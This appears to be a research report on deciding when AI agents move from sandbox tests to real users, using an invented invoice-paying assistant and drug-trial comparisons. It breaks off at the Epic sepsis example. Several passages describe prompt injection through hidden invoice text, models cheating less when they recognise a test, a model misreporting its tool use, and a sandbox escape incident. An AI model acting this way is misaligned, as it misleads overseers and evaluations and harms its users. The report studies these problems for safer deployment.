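# Staged release of AI agents: the evidence needed to move from sandbox tests to real users

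## What is released in stages, and what each stage decides

Staged release means giving a new system to its users in steps and deciding before each step whether to take it. Makers of drugs and medical devices have long worked this way. AI companies began doing so in 2019 with a model that only wrote text, and they now do the same with AI agents, which can also take actions. Developers first test an agent in a sandbox, a test environment that they control and in which its actions should have no effect outside. Later they give it to people who did not build it, in an operational setting, meaning the place and conditions of its intended use, with real accounts, data and consequences. Developers must decide whether to move from the first setting to the second, and it is hard to know what evidence should settle that decision.

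### Why an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. For release decisions, an agent can be defined more simply as an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a payment service, rather than only answering questions. This is close to the definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

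The example throughout is an invented AI agent, an office assistant that reads a small firm's mail, books appointments and pays invoices. It made no unauthorised payments in 2,000 sandbox tasks, and its developers now want to release it to a firm that did not help build it.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls a chatbot's failures informational, because the user can notice a wrong answer and discard it. An agent's failures are operational. If it pays a forged invoice, the money is gone. Errors also compound, because an agent that guesses at its second step treats the guess as fact at its third, and it usually leaves no record of having guessed. In the paper's example, a manager tells a payroll tool to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. An agent that fills in those details has made the manager's decision. The distinction is not quite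 this sharp, since people do act on bad advice from chatbots, but a person has a chance to catch a chatbot's error before it has any effect, while an agent may act without anyone checking.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far they can be undone. R0 actions change nothing. After an R1 action, whoever acted can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 action, a further step at a known and limited cost leads to an acceptable equivalent. R3 actions need another person, an outside process or open-ended effort to repair. R4 actions are irreversible. Exact restoration requires that someone saved the earlier state, that the agent has the right to write it back, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A sent email does not qualify, even if the agent can delete it, because the recipient may have read it. Undoing an action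 can also cause damage. In all eight test cases, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out edits that somebody else had made since the copy was saved.

Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 536 tools and classed 115 of them, about a fifth, as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI suggestions and agreed with the draft on only 75 of 148 ratings. In most of the disagreements, he rated the action as harder to undo. A reviewer is therefore likely to question a developer's claim that an action is reversible.

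Irreversible actions appear much rarer in actual use. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents running on its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo. Even so, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions, and an assistant whose job is sending mail and paying bills will take irreversible actions at a much higher rate than the average.

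An agent's actions can also affect people who did not choose to use it. A supplier may go unpaid, a client may turn up for an appointment that no longer exists, or a job applicant's details may go to the wrong address. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that these people should have their own way to challenge what an agent did, because a customer should not need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected. These wider effects complicate staged release, because a trial with five users can still reach everyone in their address books.

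### Stages, gates and four lines of release

A stage is a period in which the agent has a fixed set of users, permissions and safeguards. A gate is the decision whether to move from one stage to the next, together with the evidence that decision requires. Exposure is the number of users and tasks a stage puts at risk, and what can go wrong with each. Authority is what the agent may do without a person's approval.

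The agent has to stay fixed during a stage because, if the developers swap in a new model halfway through, the evidence from the first half describes a different agent. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for agents that write software, deals with this through gates that can move an agent down as well as up. It has five levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended, and each requires its own evidence. An agent that has reached a level drops back if, say, a model upgrade pushes its error measures past a threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for criteria for updating and retracting an agent as well as for releasing it.

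Staged release schemes tend to use a single scale. The readiness levels in *CAGE-1* (2026), for instance, run from an agent confined to a sandbox up to one that carries out approved workflows by itself. A single scale is easy to read, but it combines four settings that a developer can choose separately. The office assistant example shows how widely each setting can vary.

| Line of staging | A cautious setting | A wide setting |
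|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Staff at one firm that agreed to take part | Anyone who signs up |
| How many use it | Five people, a few dozen tasks a week | Thousands of firms, all day |
| What it may do | Prepares payments; a clerk approves each one | Pays without asking |
| How reversible its actions are | Payments wait a day in a queue that the firm can cancel | Payments leave at once |

It is easy to confuse who gets the agent with how many people get it, but ten friends of the developers will use it very differently from ten accounts clerks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, suggests letting a neutral board choose the early users, because a board could bring in a wider range of uses and testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

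Developers also choose what the agent may do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. They describe five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and show how one agent, with the same model and tools, could work under any of them. So an agent's ability to pay invoices alone is not a reason to let it do so, and even a very capable agent can enter its first trial with hardly any authority.

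Reversibility is separate from how much the assistant may do without asking. A rule that lets it pay up to £100 unasked limits the loss from each mistake but doesn't make any payment recoverable. Delaying payments by a day makes them recoverable, whatever their size, provided somebody checks the queue. Whether an action can be undone can still help decide whether the agent needs approval. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default policy in which an agent acts freely when its action changes nothing, acts and then notifies when it can restore everything, and never takes an irreversible action on its own.

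Moving along one line at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem. If the developers bring in fifty new firms and drop the clerk's approval in the same week, and wrong payments follow, they won't know whether the new users write stranger requests or the clerks had been catching these errors all along.

### Misuse, and the other reason for staging

Staged release in AI began with a concern about misuse. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full version over "concerns about malicious applications" and released one 8% of the size. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release". Four sizes came out over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), while OpenAI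 and outside partners studied possible harms.

OpenAI justified publishing the largest version of GPT-2 that November partly by noting that readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, rating it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. Partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence for an irreversible step, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. Staged release also depends on keeping the model private until its planned release. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model itself in 2022, but the model leaked after 12 days.

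The same worry led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Only partners received it, for defensive security work. Singh and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, named Amazon, Microsoft and Apple among the partners and counted about 40 further organisations. Two months later, the company opened the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests on cyberattacks or biology to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A less restricted version, Mythos 5, stayed with vetted users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* quotes Anthropic's reason for the release, that the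 safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

Safeguards against hostile users are the right evidence when those users are the danger, but they have little bearing on whether an agent will pay the right invoice for an honest user. That question calls for a different kind of staging, which tests whether the agent works safely for the people who rely on it. The Mythos release also included an internal gate of this kind. Before staff could use an early version widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

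The two purposes can require different early users. To limit misuse, a developer wants people it can trust, and security professionals under contract are ideal. To learn how the office assistant will behave in ordinary offices, it wants people who resemble the eventual users, including hurried ones who don't read instructions. A group chosen for its trustworthiness may teach the developer almost nothing about ordinary use. From here on, this report focuses on learning whether an agent works safely, and discusses misuse only where it affects that.

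### Promoting too early and holding back too long

A developer at a gate can err by promoting an agent that isn't ready or by holding back one that is. Drug regulators have faced both kinds of error for decades. With a trial of a given size, reducing the risk of one raises the risk of the other. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) note in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that a regulator could eliminate bad approvals by rejecting every drug.

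The usual standard in drug trials allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated what chance would do the least total harm to patients, during and after the trial, given the severity of their disease. It was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, because patients with so little time lose more by missing a working drug than by trying a useless one, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual standard. The right level of proof for each gate therefore depends on what people have to fall back on. A firm without the office assistant pays its invoices by hand, which is tedious and still leads to mistakes but is tolerable, and that is a reason to set a stricter standard.

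Releasing the assistant too early and releasing it too late harm different people. If it goes out too early, the firm using it loses money, suppliers and clients who had no say are also harmed, and the developer has to issue refunds and loses reputation. If it stays in the sandbox too long, the developer loses revenue and would-be users miss a benefit that most of them never knew they could have. Critics of drug regulation keep returning to the victims of delay because they are hard to see. The opinion article *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that a US law requiring proof that drugs work had greatly slowed the introduction of new medicines with no measurable gain in safety.

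Regulators respond to the consequences they face for their decisions. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen studies of the US Food and Drug Administration. A third of these come from research led by one scholar, Carpenter, who argues that the agency is cautious because approving a harmful drug would damage its reputation, but that press coverage and wealthy patient groups push it to approve drugs sooner by making delay damaging too. Deadlines also matter, since drugs that the agency approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to receive safety warnings or be withdrawn later.

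AI developers face less balanced pressures. A drug company cannot approve its own drug, but the developer of an agent usually decides for itself whether the agent moves to the next stage. The developer loses money with every week of delay, while other people bear much of the harm from a premature release. A scheduled launch date adds to the pressure, so developers are more likely to promote an agent too early than too late. This is a reason to write down, before the results come in, what evidence promotion requires.

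### A first trial is a smaller decision than general release

So far, "release" has meant two different steps. One is starting a user trial, which is limited use by outsiders in an operational setting to learn whether and how to proceed. The other is opening the agent to everyone.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, separates them from the point of view of a firm buying AI, which can deploy now, run a pilot or wait. Let V(k) be the expected value of being free to deploy later, for a firm whose know-how is k. Waiting is worth V(k). A pilot costs p and adds know-how ℓ, so it is worth V(k + ℓ) − p. The pilot therefore beats waiting exactly when

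V(k + ℓ) − V(k) > p,

that is, when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. If ℓ is zero, because the testers had coaching at every turn or nobody read the logs, the firm has paid p for nothing.

The model applies to developers, with one large reservation. Tewari treats p as a known sum, and the firm can stop having lost no more than that. When an agent acts on real accounts, p includes harm to users and third parties, and it has no upper limit unless the developer sets one by restricting exposure and authority in advance. A trial in which the office assistant can empty the firm's bank account lacks such a limit and is effectively a small general release.

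If a trial really does limit the possible harm, it can begin on less evidence than general release would require. The developers need good reason to think that the worst plausible outcome is tolerable and that the trial will teach them something. They don't need to show that the assistant is safe for every office, since that is partly what they hope to find out. General release requires more evidence, and the larger the market, the more it requires. Montazerhodjat and Lo similarly argue that a drug meant for 100,000 patients should face a larger trial than one meant for 10,000. Completing 2,000 sandbox tasks without an unauthorised payment might therefore justify a trial in which a clerk approves every payment, but it would be far from enough to let the same assistant pay unsupervised in thousands of firms. Even for the supervised trial, the value of that record depends on whether the sandbox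 contained anything that could have led the assistant to make a wrong payment.

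## What sandbox tests can and cannot show

The invoices, suppliers and clerk in the office assistant's 2,000 sandbox tasks are all invented. For evidence from settings like this, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If the assistant has never been tested with a user who gives the wrong supplier's name, another thousand error-free invoices won't show that it can handle that mistake.

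Developers use five main kinds of sandbox test, which run roughly from the least realistic to the most.

| Kind of test | What goes in | What developers measure | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task set | Written tasks with known right answers | Share of tasks completed | Real work resembles the tasks, and the answer key is right |
| Simulated tools and accounts | A mock mailbox, ledger and bank | The state in which the agent leaves them | Live systems respond as the mock ones do |
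| Simulated users | A language model with private notes on whom to play and what to ask for | Success over a whole conversation | People would say much the same things in the same order |
| Attacks by hired testers | Deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave | Which attacks work | Outside attackers are no more skilled or patient |
| Replay of recorded requests | Real requests to an earlier system | How often the new model misbehaves | Future requests will resemble past ones |

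### Fixed tasks and simulated tools

τ-bench, a widely used task set, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each, an agent handles a customer's request by looking up and changing records in a mock database, within a written company policy. The agent passes if the database ends in exactly the right state and its replies contain the required information. Software can check both, so developers can rerun the whole set after every change.

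A sandbox test's scoring can be wrong in both directions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers and then asked them whether the agent had done the job. They judged 70.6% of the runs scored as failures to be successes, and 33% of the runs scored as passes to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can also be wrong, since someone may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. But a pass rate still measures something narrower than whether users got what they needed.

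A model that scores high on fixed tasks may also still fall short in a real job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from the research institute Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, met the institute's standard for an employee.

An agent also needs something to act on, but developers can rarely recreate the full state of a live mailbox or bank account, and testing an agent on the live version risks the harm they are testing for. They can instead have a second language model invent the tools' responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's own staff. The team showed a judge model pairs of sessions, one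 real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it then stood, a store of past tool responses and read-only network services.

That is encouraging for coding, where developers can copy most of what the agent touches. Other work involves events they can't copy, such as a supplier resending an invoice with new bank details. Mock tools also tend to work every time, whereas live ones can time out, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

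Evidence of this kind is weakest for the actions that matter most. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change live systems. The office assistant's developers may likewise find it far easier to show that it reads invoices correctly than that it can be trusted to pay them.

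### Simulated users compared with people

In τ-bench, a language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. In 2026, two research teams replaced this simulated customer with people and kept the agent and the scoring the same.

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults through an online platform, and three different people attempted each of the 165 tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. They also ran the same agent with 31 different simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the simulated users based on general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%, so a developer who relied on the simulation with the highest score would have overstated the agent's success by 14 percentage points. The agent's success rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues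 attribute this to the models' difficulty with complicated instructions.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, which they set by running every task five times with a simulated user. About 40 people in each of nine groups then did four tasks each (one group, of older speakers of African American Vernacular English, had only 22). To compare the two kinds of user, the team calculated

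ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Zero would mean that simulation predicted the human result at every level.

For American participants, the figure was 15.1 percentage points. Most of this did not show in the overall averages, because errors at different levels cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 45.2% of Americans, less than five points below the simulated rate, which was 50% by design. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

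The way the team chose the tasks probably explains part of that pattern. An agent that has failed a task five times out of five will often do better on the sixth attempt, whoever the user is. But this can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the simulated results were the same for all of them. A single simulated score would have hidden those differences entirely. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively.

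The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but for only 24.5% of those with people. In the human conversations, the user had usually misunderstood something or done only part of what the task required. A developer who relies on simulated failures may therefore work on the agent's execution and miss the user errors that will cause most failures after release.

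Both studies paid people to act out a written task. Nobody's own money or holiday was at stake, so the difference between simulated users and real customers could be larger than either study found.

### Why simulated users make the work easier

A simulated user gets all its information at the start, in clear prose, including the order number and the limits on what to accept. A real clerk has to find the invoice and may not know that the agent needs it. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested how well seven models kept to the user's role when explicitly told to wait until the agent asked for information. Giving it away early was still the most common fault, with 480 cases in 2,618 conversations. One simulated customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request.

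Such lapses barely show in the results. Early disclosure raised or lowered the agent's pass rate by about four points on average. But it made the agent's job easier, saving about one tool call in successful conversations. Jain and Sandhu relied on a language model to judge the role-playing and ran each task once per simulated user, so the exact counts are uncertain.

Models playing customers are probably more polite than real customers because companies train them to be helpful assistants. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, one of the models playing customers, used polite language in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. People complained when they were annoyed, while the simulated users were more likely to suggest another approach. Simulated customers also vary much less than several hundred real people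 do, because a single model plays all of them.

Using a more capable model or giving it better instructions doesn't reliably make it behave more like people. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's prompt to correct the differences they had found between it and people. Some of its behaviors became more like people's, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, where people compared with other people scored 92.7.

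The choice of simulated user can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. Jain and Sandhu tested the same GPT-5.5-based agent on 375 tasks and got average scores from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the user. Some tests are more reliable. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which places an agent and a simulated user among mock apps, found that only 4 of 312 replies from its simulated user were wrong, and its scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across different user models. Still, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the user raised the agent's main score from 39.2 to 44.5.

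Sandbox tests need simulated users that reproduce an agent's successes and failures with real people, and sounding human does not guarantee this. *SWE-Together* (2026) made simulated users nearly indistinguishable from people in coding sessions, where four annotators compared the two and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time. But *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) checked simulated users against 483 human conversations and found that the most human-sounding methods were not always the best at reproducing the agent's real successes and failures. Developers can measure how well a simulator reproduces these outcomes only by collecting some conversations with people.

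### Attacks by hired testers

Hired testers can be as rude and deceptive as a test requires. One of their main methods for testing agents is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to try to make it act against its user. For example, a tester might send the office assistant an invoice that contains an instruction in white text to pay a different account.

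One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed campaign is harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a particularly serious way round the model's safeguards. That result depends on how long the testers tried and how skilled they were. It also concerns a general-purpose model. A firm that connects such a model to its email and bank accounts creates new routes for attack, which it has to test with its own attacks.

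Attack tests are also a poor guide to how often things will go wrong in ordinary use, because their prompts are chosen to cause trouble and poorly represent the requests most people send. OpenAI keeps a collection of real prompts that led its earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether results on these prompts had predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next release. For the kinds whose frequency changed substantially, the prediction was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

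### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of all the tests so far is that the model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave differently than it would in real use, either more carefully because somebody is checking or more carelessly because it infers that the payments aren't real.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always telling them apart. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues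 found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. For an AI office assistant, a mailbox with no old mail might be a similar clue.

Both teams asked the models directly, which shows whether they can detect a test, not whether they would think about it unprompted. Recognising a test also matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that models' compliance with requests differed by more than 1% when they believed they were being observed in only five of 25 models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues,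 who found that models which remark in their reasoning that they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities.

Newer models may respond more to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, very tentative by its own account, that gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test would make it look far more honest than it is.

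Developers have begun to report that models can tell when they are being tested, but they do not yet correct their results for it. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can adjust the audit's result. At least one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

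### Replaying recorded requests

Developers can make a sandbox test more realistic by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, stripped of identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour serves as a forecast of the share in real use. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

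Replay made the tests look more natural. GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, whereas traditional tests had produced rates many times higher. Replayed conversations can still look like tests because their earlier replies come from the old model. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed after they had replaced its last nine messages.

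The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and for GPT-5.4 it fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the collection of troublesome prompts on the same categories. Most forecasts of the rate itself were within a factor of two to five. Yet across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate in 11 categories, and its advantage was clearest in those where the rate shifted.

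Replay's largest error involved a tool. Some GPT-5 models used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 answer requests from its own real traffic in the test environment. The rates still didn't match, so most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Agents do most of their work through tools, so reproducing the live environment is the part of replay that needs the most care.

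*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a test built from past requests also omits work that was never recorded, including requests that somebody turned away at the start. The problem is harder for the office assistant because nobody has used it yet. Its developers could replay a firm's old mail, but the senders were writing to a clerk who knew them. Replay also can't show whether the firm would notice a wrong payment, because a recorded user can't react to a new reply. Williams and colleagues themselves warn against relying on old requests when a new model gains substantially new powers, and that warning applies to an assistant that has just received access to a bank account.

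Developers without traffic of their own can use public data as a partial substitute. When the team replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat contains only chats, and nobody has shown that the method works as well with public records of agents performing tasks.

### Where a sandbox is the better place to test

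Sandbox tests are cheap to repeat. One of the more faithful simulated users in Jain and Sandhu's study cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, so simulating the user in the office assistant's 2,000 tasks would cost around $35, plus the cost of running the assistant. Seshadri and colleagues allowed people up to 40 minutes for four tasks, and at that pace 2,000 tasks would take more than 300 hours. Repeating tests many times exposes faults that appear only once in several hundred attempts, but even a long run without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

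Developers can also stage events that are too rare to wait for or too harmful to allow. They can send the assistant a hundred versions of a forged invoice, or cut the bank connection halfway through a payment, without anyone losing money. Replay is a weak test for rare events, because a disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Dangerous tests require a sandbox that contains the agent, and sandboxes have failed to do this, as in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reported the incident in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, and OpenAI reviewed it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

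Sandbox tests are more reliable for comparing two versions of an agent than for predicting how either will do in the field. If both versions face the same tasks and the same simulated user, much of the error affects both scores alike, though it doesn't always cancel out. Suppose the new version of the office assistant asks for a missing invoice number and the old one guesses. A simulated user that always supplies the number in its first message will make the two look equally good. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing versions broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the same version still does better.

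## Why systems that pass in the laboratory fail in the field

Attrition is the share of systems that pass one stage but fail at a later one or are stopped there by their makers. Some attrition occurs even after a good laboratory test, and it adds up over several stages. The drug industry's figures illustrate this best because the industry has counted its failures for decades.

### Attrition in drug development

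A new drug goes through three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in larger groups of patients. The success rate at each phase is a conditional probability, because it covers only drugs that passed everything before. Multiplying the rates gives the chance of getting all the way through:

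P(approval) = P(pass I) × P(pass II | passed I) × P(pass III | passed I and II) × P(approval | passed all three)

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 2014 to 2023, based on 10,954 programmes that each tested one drug for one disease.

| Stage | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
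| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

Fewer than 7% of programmes that start human trials are expected to end in an approved drug. This estimate combines the success rates for each phase and does not follow one group of programmes from start to finish. The drugs that reached regulators in 2014 had started trials years earlier, so the estimate assumes that new programmes will face the same odds at every phase. It also leaves out drugs still in a trial. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*, which covers an earlier edition of the same data, explains that a programme is counted when it leaves a phase, usually because it advances or is suspended.

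Drugs can be suspended for reasons other than a failed test. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of studies and attributed 77% of failures to biological causes such as poor safety or efficacy. The other causes were strategic, economic or undisclosed. The researchers, several of whom belong to groups that oppose animal testing, use the figure to argue that animal tests predict human results poorly. They found an overall attrition rate of between 80% and 91% since the 1960s, which is close to Chancellor's.

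Moving a treatment from animals to people is the nearest equivalent to leaving the sandbox, and its success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that 20% had led to human trials. Among 83 drug therapies with a known outcome, only three (3.6%) were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested in the animals. Including four approvals with caveats and 29 drugs approved for some other use raises the rate to 43%.

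Doing better at one stage of testing doesn't guarantee doing better at the next. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, drugs discovered with AI have passed Phase I nearly 90% of the time, against 40–65% historically, but they pass Phase II about 40% of the time, no better than other drugs. One explanation is that most of these programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Likewise, a sandbox test in which an office assistant makes no unauthorised payments is little evidence that it will make authorised ones correctly.

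### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 30% of candidate agents are fit for the field, meaning that they would work safely in their operational setting. A laboratory test passes 90% of the fit ones and 40% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 270 fit agents and 280 unfit ones pass. The chance that an agent which passed is fit is therefore

P(fit | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 49%.

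The test was useful, since passing it raised an agent's chance of succeeding in the field from 30% to 49%. But slightly more than half of the agents that passed will still fail there, even if nobody cheated or made a mistake.

Developers can raise the share of passing agents that are fit by using a stricter test or starting with better candidates. If the test passed only 10% of unfit agents, 79% of those that passed would be fit. With the original test, 77% would be fit if the starting pool were 60% fit, but only 20% if the pool were 10% fit, which may be realistic for a new kind of product. A minor update to a proven agent can therefore be much more likely to be fit than the first agent allowed to pay bills, even if both pass the same test.

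A second test helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. With the same pass rates and fully independent errors, it would raise the 49% to 68%. Repeating the first test in the same sandbox would help much less, because most of the unfit agents that passed once would pass again.

### Why the best score is too high

Agents also disappoint in the field because developers usually test many versions and keep the one with the best score, which may be partly luck. Suppose the office assistant's developers run 20 versions on 100 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 70%. Chance alone will spread their scores, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the top version will score about 78% on average. The developers then release an agent that looks eight points better than it is. When it succeeds 70% of the time in use, they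 may wrongly blame the users for the drop.

In practice some versions really are better. The best estimate of a version's true rate then lies somewhere between its own score and the average of the pool:

expected true rate = average + r × (score − average)

Here r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between versions. If true success rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points, r is 9 / (9 + 21), or 0.3. A version that scores 80% in a pool averaging 70% should then succeed about 73% of the time.

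Testing each version on more tasks reduces the overestimate that comes from picking the top scorer. With 1,000 tasks per version, the best score among 20 identical versions would exceed their true success rate by less than three percentage points on average. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes the part of the overestimate due to luck. But if the winner came first because it suits the sandbox's simulated user especially well, fresh tasks with the same simulated user will still overstate how well it works with real users.

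### The Epic sepsis model

This arithmetic holds even if the field matches the laboratory, but the two usually differ. A sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals adopted shows how much the difference can matter. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

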